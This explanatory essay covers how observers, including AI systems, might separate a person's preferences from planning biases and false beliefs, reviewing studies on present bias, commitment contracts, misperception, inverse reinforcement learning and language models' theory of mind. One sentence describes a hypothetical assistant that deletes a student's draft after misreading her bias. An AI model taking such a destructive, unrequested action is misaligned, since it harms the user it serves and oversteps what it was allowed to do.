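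A person with β = 0.8 and the same costs would be less likely to pay on any given day. But if the largest cost is about 1,090 instead, her daily chances of paying are very close to the time-consistent person's. An observer with enough data could tell the two apart, but Heffetz and colleagues judge the difference too small to detect in practice, even though their observer already knew the general shape of the cost distribution. Whether the person was naive or sophisticated made no visible difference.

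Everyone speeds up as a deadline approaches, whatever their β, so speeding up does not by itself show present bias. Heffetz and colleagues recommend varying the effort and the money separately. Effort is immediate and a fine comes later, so someone with β = 0.8 and δ = 1 values a 10-unit reduction in the effort of paying at 10, but a 10-unit cut in the fine at only 8. A time-consistent person with the same δ would value both at 10. But an observer can seldom measure how much effort a task takes.

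Forgetting is easier to test for. A reminder should change the behaviour only of people who had forgotten the fine, though a stern letter might also frighten those who had remembered. Heffetz and colleagues used a change in the timing of reminder letters to study forgotten parking tickets in New York. Payment dates alone are weaker evidence. If people forget quickly enough, their daily chance of paying falls during the long period before a deadline, which would not happen if they remembered. But a mixed population can produce the same fall, because the most organised people pay early and those who remain are less likely to pay on any given day.

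### Does accepting a commitment show foresight?

If Beth asked the owner of D2 not to serve her, that would look like decisive evidence of a planning bias, because someone with consistent preferences and no fear of making mistakes has nothing to gain from losing an option.

However, a person who knows she is careless can gain from commitment. The earlier walker is 3.8 better off walking past D2. If alpha is 2, she goes in by mistake so rarely that closing D2 is worth only 0.002 to her. But if alpha is 0.5, she goes in by mistake 13 percent of the time, and closing D2 is worth about 0.5. She would give up some utility to have D2 closed, even though it doesn't tempt her at all.

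People may also accept a commitment because they have misjudged the offer. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* with 1,248 gym members. They offered each member a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member visited at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment attracted 64 percent of members when it required eight visits, 49 percent when it required twelve, and 32 percent when it required sixteen. The members who chose it seemed to be giving up a sure $80 to make themselves exercise.

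Carrera and colleagues also offered $80 on the condition that the person visited *fewer* than eight, twelve or sixteen times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted, although few people join a gym to go less. Members who accepted a contract to go more were also more likely to accept one to go less. In a later version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who took the first kind also took the second. Random errors in judging the offers can explain why someone would take both, which a wish for self-control can't easily do. Carrera and colleagues found no sign that people had confused the two contracts.

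The study also measured foresight without relying on whether members accepted a contract. Suppose a member expects to make eight visits and someone offers her an extra dollar per visit. If she thinks she is time-consistent, this small increase should be worth about $8 to her. If she would pay more, she must value the extra visits it will lead her to make. On average, members valued a change in their own behaviour at between $1.78 and $3.00 per visit. Members who valued this change more were no more likely to accept the contracts.

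The members were partly naive. Carrera and colleagues estimated an average β of 0.55, while members chose as though they believed it was 0.84. Telling some members about their past attendance, and warning them that people at this gym tended to overestimate their visits, made them more realistic about themselves but less likely to accept a contract for more visits.

This seems to contradict Breig and colleagues, whose summary increased the demand for commitment, probably because the commitments were different. A student who committed made it more likely that her morning plan would take effect, whatever she wanted by the evening. A gym member who accepted a contract could still stay at home and lose $80, so a member who understood herself better had more reason to refuse. Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who accepted the contracts were worse off by $8 to $19 on average. An observer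 who offers Beth a commitment should therefore choose one that removes the option instead of penalizing it, and should also offer her one that would push her towards D2. If she accepts both, he has learned little about temptation.

Some researchers ask people to predict their own behaviour, and treat anyone who predicts it correctly as sophisticated. In *Misinterpreting Yourself*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025) argue that a naive person can pass this test too. Such a person notices that he keeps doing more of something than he expected. He doesn't want to conclude that he is impatient, so he revises some other belief.

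A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. A smoker's enjoyment of his nth cigarette of the day is 10 − n, and each cigarette does 8 units of harm later. He counts only half the harm, so he stops after six cigarettes, when his enjoyment falls to 4. But he believes that he counts the harm in full, so he can explain smoking six a day only by supposing that his enjoyment is 14 − n, perhaps because smoking helps him concentrate. He now correctly predicts that he will smoke six a day.

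He mispredicts his own behavior when the incentives change. If the later harm rises to 10, he expects to cut down to four cigarettes, since 14 − 4 = 10. But he still counts only half of the harm and smokes five. Heidhues and colleagues note that experienced payday borrowers in an earlier study also mispredicted how they would respond when incentives changed. To test Beth's foresight, a researcher should therefore ask her how she would act in a situation she has not yet met.

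The smoker also shows how the false-belief and temptation explanations can combine. He holds a false belief about cigarettes *because* he is naive about his impatience. Correcting that belief might help for a while, but Heidhues and colleagues predict that he will cut down less than he expects and then find another reason to smoke.

### People who misread the evidence

In the table, we assume that a person with a false belief changes her mind when she sees the truth, but she may misperceive the evidence. *From Observation to Intervention*, by Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), examines when an observer, such as software that adapts to its user, could detect such misperception.

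In one model, a person repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which succeeds or fails. She keeps a belief about how often each one succeeds. Before every choice, she draws one plausible success rate for each option from her beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. The observer sees what she chooses but not whether it succeeds.

Suppose her perception has a fixed bias. She sees a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, then she sees successes with probability

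ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

For instance, a café may serve a good meal on 60 percent of days. A regular customer recognises every good meal (u = 1) but also thinks that half of the bad ones are good (v = 0.5), so she judges the meal good on 60 + 20 = 80 percent of days. A customer who judges meals accurately would do so equally often at a café that serves a good meal on 80 percent of days. If the two customers start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, every sequence of choices is equally likely for both.

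The proof by Biechy and colleagues applies this reasoning to every option at once. An observer who can't rule out either world will never learn from actions alone whether the person is biased. This result depends on the observer not knowing the outcomes. If he ate at the café himself and found it good on only 60 percent of days, he could start to tell the two customers apart.

Confirmation bias, by contrast, depends on what the person already believes. In this version, she recognises every success, but the more confident she is in an option, the more likely she is to see its failures as successes. She can get permanently stuck with a poor option because nothing she experiences seems to count against it.

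An observer can expose confirmation bias by deliberately making the person's favourite option fail. Someone who perceives the failures accurately soon gives the option up, while someone with a strong bias keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the biased person starts out confident enough, some finite run of failures will distinguish the two types with as small a chance of error as the observer wants.

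In one simulation, the person initially expected her favourite to succeed five times in six, and its rivals about one time in three. After 16 failures in a row, someone with accurate perception expected the favourite to succeed only 23 percent of the time and usually chose a rival. By then, the next choices of the two types overlapped by no more than 10 percent. The formula in the proof would have required 260 failures, so it is very conservative.

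However, the simulated people were extremely biased. At the start they would have noticed only about one failure in 3,600. The test also worked for weaker biases, but only up to a point, because a mildly biased person eventually gives up the option too. There were no human participants, so the simulations can't show whether a real person who persists is biased, acting from habit or assuming she has had bad luck.

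An observer may also learn nothing about a fixed bias by staging failures. Suppose a customer overlooks some good meals but never mistakes a bad one for a good one (v = 0). If the observer arranges a bad meal for this customer, she sees it as bad and reacts just as a customer with accurate perception would at a worse café, so the observer still can't tell them apart. Biechy and colleagues leave open which tests would reveal a fixed bias when v is above 0, and whether actions alone could ever reveal confirmation bias.

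The test harms the person under observation, even if she has no bias. When the observer forced people to keep choosing the failing option, those with accurate perception went through an average of about 16 failures. When he let them choose freely and staged a failure only if they picked that option, the test took 27 rounds instead of 16, but they suffered only 9.6 failures. Biechy and colleagues think even 16 failures would be too disruptive for real use, since people would lose trust or leave. They say nobody should fabricate outcomes, and any such test needs consent and low stakes. A friend who had the café spoil Beth's lunch 16 times would do her far more harm than he could make up for by saving her a few steps.

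## Can the bias be learned from data instead of assumed?

Every test in the previous section compares explanations that somebody has already written down. Closing D2 for a day can show whether Beth fears temptation or enjoys the walk, but only because the observer has a model of each possibility. It would be easier if he could record many of Beth's choices and let an algorithm infer both what she wants and how she plans.

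*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proved that a person's choices alone cannot reveal both their preferences and their bias, however many choices the observer records.

### Planners and rewards

The observer in the proof has every advantage. He knows Beth's whole policy, so he can already predict what she would do in any situation. He wants to split the policy into a *reward*, which is how much each action in each situation is worth to her, and a *planner*, which is whatever turns that reward into actions. The planner includes all her biases and false beliefs. A planner p and a reward R fit the policy π if

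p(R) = π

Any reward is consistent with Beth's choices under some planner, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always does what Beth does.

Take Fred, who buys nicotine patches and smokes anyway. Each of these pairs predicts exactly what he does:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | Whatever Fred does is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0 |
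| Takes the action with the lowest reward | Whatever Fred does is worth −1, and anything else is worth 0 |
| Follows a fixed routine and ignores rewards | Nothing is worth anything |
| Plans ahead but gives in to cravings | Not smoking is worth more than smoking |

Most people would choose the last row, but Fred's behaviour supports it no better than the others.

The trick in the second row works for any planner. Let −p be the planner that does with a reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. Then

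−p(−R) = p(R) = π

So an Alice who loves donuts and plans well makes the same choices as an Alice who hates donuts and always picks the worst plan she can find. We can't tell them apart by closing D2 or doubling every utility, because both Alices respond the same way to any change.

If the observer knew that Alice planned optimally, he could learn her reward, apart from its scale and an added constant, by watching her in enough different environments. More environments don't help when he doesn't know how she plans.

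This ignorance can lead someone who wants to help to do harm. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017): whatever the helper does, there is some reward under which he falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Suppose a friend has to choose between a donut and the café meal for Alice. One is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but he doesn't know which. If he picks the café, she may lose 2, the largest possible loss. If he tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average, whichever she prefers. Without some assumption about how she plans, he cannot improve on the coin.

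### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually keep the simplest. The theory that Alice reliably finds her worst plan seems needlessly complicated, so we might expect a preference for simplicity to rule it out.

To test this idea, Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Their argument has three steps:

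1. Any pair that fits Fred contains his policy, because running the planner on the reward produces it. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the first three pairs in the table. Those pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible.
3. Two minus signs turn any pair (p, R) into (−p, −R), so these two pairs have nearly the same length.

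Length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair takes a single character. The argument therefore depends on using a language in which simple operations, such as flipping a sign or finding the largest of several numbers, are short. Ordinary languages seem to qualify, but nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language.

Explanations of "nearly the same length" can also have very different prior probabilities. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, a ten-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand. But such a difference would be a poor reason to believe that Fred wants to quit, because the choice of programming language determines which pair is longer, and code that finds the smallest number is as short as code that finds the largest.

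Mindermann and Armstrong go further and conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the first three in the table. It would have to specify the exact strength of every bias. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair would also have to settle what counts as rational, a question on which cultures differ and individuals change their minds. The conjecture is plausible but unproven. Even if it is wrong, the sensible pair can be only slightly simpler than the other three, because those are already close to the shortest possible.

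### Assumptions that would be enough

The observer needs at least one assumption that behaviour alone can't confirm. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions *normative assumptions*. They concern which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational. The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

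The theorem doesn't apply to the hand-built model of Evans and colleagues because the model includes only a few kinds of planner, none of them anti-rational. An observer could instead assume that people plan fairly well, or that he knows what they want in some tasks. Reddy and colleagues made the second assumption about their Lunar Lander players.

He could also count Fred's regret as evidence. If regret usually follows choices with a low reward, then Fred's regret after each cigarette suggests that Fred wants to quit rather than keep smoking. Mindermann and Armstrong doubt that people's own accounts could settle what they want, since changes as trivial as the order of the questions can alter what people say they value. That is a good reason not to treat Fred's account as final, but it could still be much better than having no account from him.

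### Training a network to plan like a person

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much such assumptions would help. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Her mistake was a false belief about how long the work would take. An observer who attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and an assistant trying to help her might then delete her draft so that she could write it again.

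To avoid choosing a bias in advance, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the person's planner. The network takes a map and a reward and gives a probability for each action. The algorithm can then infer the person's reward by adjusting the reward until the network's actions match the person's.

They assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar maps, but that isn't enough, because an anti-rational person, who seeks the lowest reward, could be just as consistent. In one version, the observer therefore also knew the rewards on 7,000 maps. He used them to train the network and then inferred the rewards on 1,000 other maps. In the other version, he knew no rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal. The network first learned to imitate simulated optimal planners, and then the algorithm adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the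 person's choices on 8,000 maps.

The people were simulated walkers on grids of 196 squares, seven of which gave a positive or negative reward. A step sometimes took them sideways by accident. Some walkers were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some had false beliefs about what their actions do. Overconfident walkers thought their steps were more reliable than they were, so they took risky short cuts, while underconfident walkers made long detours around unlikely dangers.

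For each method, Shah and colleagues worked out the best plan for the inferred reward and calculated what percentage of the maximum true reward that plan would earn. Each cell below gives this percentage first for walkers without noise and then, after the slash, for walkers who also followed the softmax rule.

| Walker | Assume optimal planning | Assume softmax noise | Learn from known rewards | Start near optimal | Exact planner |
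|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86 / 53 | 74 / 77 | 91 / 99 | 88 / 76 | 96 / 48 |
| Sophisticated | 88 / 52 | 77 / 75 | 92 / 99 | 88 / 77 | 97 / 48 |
| Short-sighted | 83 / 78 | 77 / 91 | 81 / 96 | 83 / 92 | 88 / 83 |
| Overconfident | 88 / 7 | 71 / 84 | 82 / 79 | 87 / 86 | 98 / 9 |
| Underconfident | 88 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 87 / 91 | 89 / 92 | 99 / 92 |

Across these walkers and two without any bias, learning from known rewards scored 89.5 percent on average, and the near-optimal start scored 86.4 percent. Assuming softmax noise scored 79.7 percent, and assuming optimal planning scored 67.0 percent.

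Shah and colleagues were still cautious, because a neural network plans only approximately. The last column shows results with an exact planner in place of the network. When the walker was optimal, the exact planner earned 98.1 percent of the maximum, while the learned planners earned between 86 and 89 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias.

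Their results support that conclusion for walkers without noise. For most of the noisy walkers, the exact planner did much worse than the learned ones, presumably because it treated random steps as deliberate. It averaged only 71.9 percent over all twelve kinds of walker.

The near-optimal start was essential for learning useful rewards. Without it, the rewards learned by adjusting the planner and rewards together earned just 2.6 percent of the maximum. Yet this version correctly predicted 71 percent of the naive walker's steps on rearranged maps, compared with 62 percent for the version with the near-optimal start. As the theorem allows, the algorithm had found a planner and a reward that predicted well together, although the reward was almost useless by itself.

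A real Alice would not take 8,000 walks for an observer, and her biases might differ between a donut shop and work. The network also doesn't label the bias it has learned, so an observer might be able to tell that she wants the café meal but not whether temptation or a false belief led her to D2. A friend would need to know the cause to help her.

Shah and colleagues recommended a compromise between learning everything from data and relying on known biases. Two later methods do this by taking the form of the bias from psychology and estimating its strength from data.

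### What a driver leaves out of the plan

The simulated drivers of Banerjee and colleagues plan as if the objects they ignore weren't there. Before the bias comes in, a set of noticed objects, C, has the value

V(C) − number of objects in C

where V(C) is the score that the resulting plan would really earn. The bias adds λ for every object of a particular type in the set. The driver then chooses a set by the softmax rule.

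For example, suppose that noticing an icy patch between two traffic cones would gain a driver 2 points, while noticing one beside a parked car would gain her 20. If λ for ice is −10, the patch between the cones has a total of 2 − 1 − 10 = −9, so she almost always ignores it. The patch beside the car has a total of 20 − 1 − 10 = 9, so she almost always notices it. If λ is −100, she ignores both. (The gains are invented, but the simulated drivers behaved similarly at these values of λ.)

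A false belief could produce the same data as a bias. A driver who ignores ice on the road steers exactly like one who thinks the road is dry. If the inattention is mild, raising the stakes can separate the two explanations, because the inattentive driver notices ice beside a parked car and the misinformed driver doesn't. If the inattention is very strong, she misses the ice even there, and the test fails. Warning the driver about the ice wouldn't separate the explanations either, since a warning both corrects a false belief and attracts attention.

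In the model, the driver decides whether the ice is worth noticing by using the score she would actually earn, which depends on where the ice is. Someone who had never seen the ice couldn't calculate that score, so the method assumes from the start that she isn't simply ignorant.

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether the driver might like ice. They took 100 drives by a simulated driver with λ = −10 and fitted a model with full attention, bonuses for driving on ice, random errors and an adjustable discount rate. The best-fitting model was noisier than the original driver and sometimes missed the destination. It also largely avoided one of two icy gaps that the original driver had used about equally. This is evidence against a simple preference for ice, but a reward that could vary with every position and action would probably fit much better.

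A more realistic simulator used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The observer could recover the biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. He still knew every driver's reward, so the test doesn't show that he could infer a driver's goal and attention together.

### How far ahead people look

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards and foresight from how people played two computer games. In one, 52 people guided a pedestrian across a road within 30 seconds. In the other, from an earlier study, 47 people overtook cars on a highway.

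Their method infers one reward and trains several planners on it. Each planner adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. Another network estimates how much weight to give each planner in each situation. On the highway, the planners' horizons ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.

The method predicted 64.7 percent of actions in the crossing game and 71.8 percent on the highway, in rounds it had not seen. A standard method with unlimited foresight predicted 54.9 and 62.9 percent. Only part of the improvement came from letting foresight vary with the situation, because a version that kept the mix of planners fixed during each round reached 61.7 and 67.5 percent. Imitating people without inferring any reward was more accurate than all three, at 68.9 and 79.4 percent.

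The inferred goals changed little. The rewards from the new method correlated at about 0.75 and 0.86 with those from the standard method, not far from the agreement between repeated runs of the same method. In the crossing game, moving forward had a higher inferred reward than standing still under both methods, even in places where people mostly stood still. Assuming limited foresight therefore changed the explanation of *how* people crossed more than the explanation of what they wanted. We may not be able to conclude much about Alice from this, since hardly anyone doubts that a player in a crossing game wants to get across.

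False beliefs could have affected these data too. A player who thinks a car is faster than it is may wait too long, and one who thinks it is slower may step out too soon. The method doesn't model such beliefs separately, so it attributes these mistakes to foresight or reward. One way to check for false beliefs would be to show players each car's speed. Kim and colleagues suggest testing their measure of foresight by putting people under time pressure, which should make them plan less far ahead.

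They also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire responses, but the results are weak evidence that it measures a real trait. People whose foresight varied more reported less anxiety (correlation −0.295), but the link was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for their scores in the game. Impulsivity was significantly related to how foresight changed near other cars on the highway, but not near cars in the crossing game. The highway measure was also poorly reproducible across training runs.

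The same difficulty arises with language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates both from models' choices in games, but cautions that the estimates don't establish a unique split between the two. In games where the outcome depends on what others do, a model's wrong expectations about them could be mistaken for preferences.

### Do language models share people's assumptions?

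If people share normative assumptions, language models may have learned them from human writing. An observer could then describe Alice's walk to a language model and ask why she stopped at D2, without having to list the possible explanations himself.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested a related ability in GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. The models read about people choosing between sets of candies and judged which choices showed a stronger liking for a particular candy. For instance, someone who picks one candy over two others probably likes it more than someone who picks it over one other.

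People had already ranked 47 such choices, and their rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a Bayesian model that assumes choosers are rational apart from softmax noise. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's. The correlation was 0.87 when the choices were between electric shocks instead of candies.

But a model can agree with people about others' preferences and still be wrong about how others choose. Liu and colleagues also asked the models to predict real people's choices in 9,831 problems about gambles. GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions correlated 0.94 with the option of highest expected value, while people's actual choices correlated only 0.48. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to the human choices.

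Like people, these models seem to overestimate how rational others are. An observer who does this might well conclude that Alice preferred D2's donuts. But the candy task didn't offer false beliefs or temptation as explanations, so it can't show which of the two the models would choose.

All five models are several generations old, and the evidence on newer ones comes from different tasks. Prolific (2026) reports that GPT-5 outperformed a group of people on a test where players must act on their reasoning about others' beliefs instead of answering questions. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found differences between human and model reasoning in two kinds of game. They recommend more research before anyone uses language models to simulate people in such settings.

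How well a model handles a false belief may depend on who holds it. According to PsyPost's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, one group of models correctly handled 95 percent of false beliefs stated in the third person but only 62.6 percent of those stated in the first person. The difference matters if Alice explains her walk by saying "I believe D1 is closed".

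Language models can also mistake good reasoning for bad. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), models used background frequencies accurately in their own judgements, but when a person did the same, they criticised that person as inaccurate and immoral. People show a similar double standard. Suppose Beth expects the Noodle Shop to be open because it is open on most Tuesdays. A model with this double standard might call her careless, although it would have made the same guess.

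None of these studies gave a model a detour like Alice's and asked whether a false belief, temptation or a slip explained it. The animations of gems and lettered blocks would suit such a test. Even if a model gave the same answers as people, it might have reached them differently. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) likewise warns that matching choices by people and models don't establish a shared mechanism.

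An observer can also use a language model for only part of the inference. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a system in which a language model generates hypotheses about what a person might prefer and estimates how likely her actions would be under each one. A separate calculation then applies Bayes' rule. In the test, which resembled Beth's walk, an agent headed for one of several restaurants, some of which were closed. The combined system did better than the language models alone. But the observer still depends on the language model to include temptation among the hypotheses.
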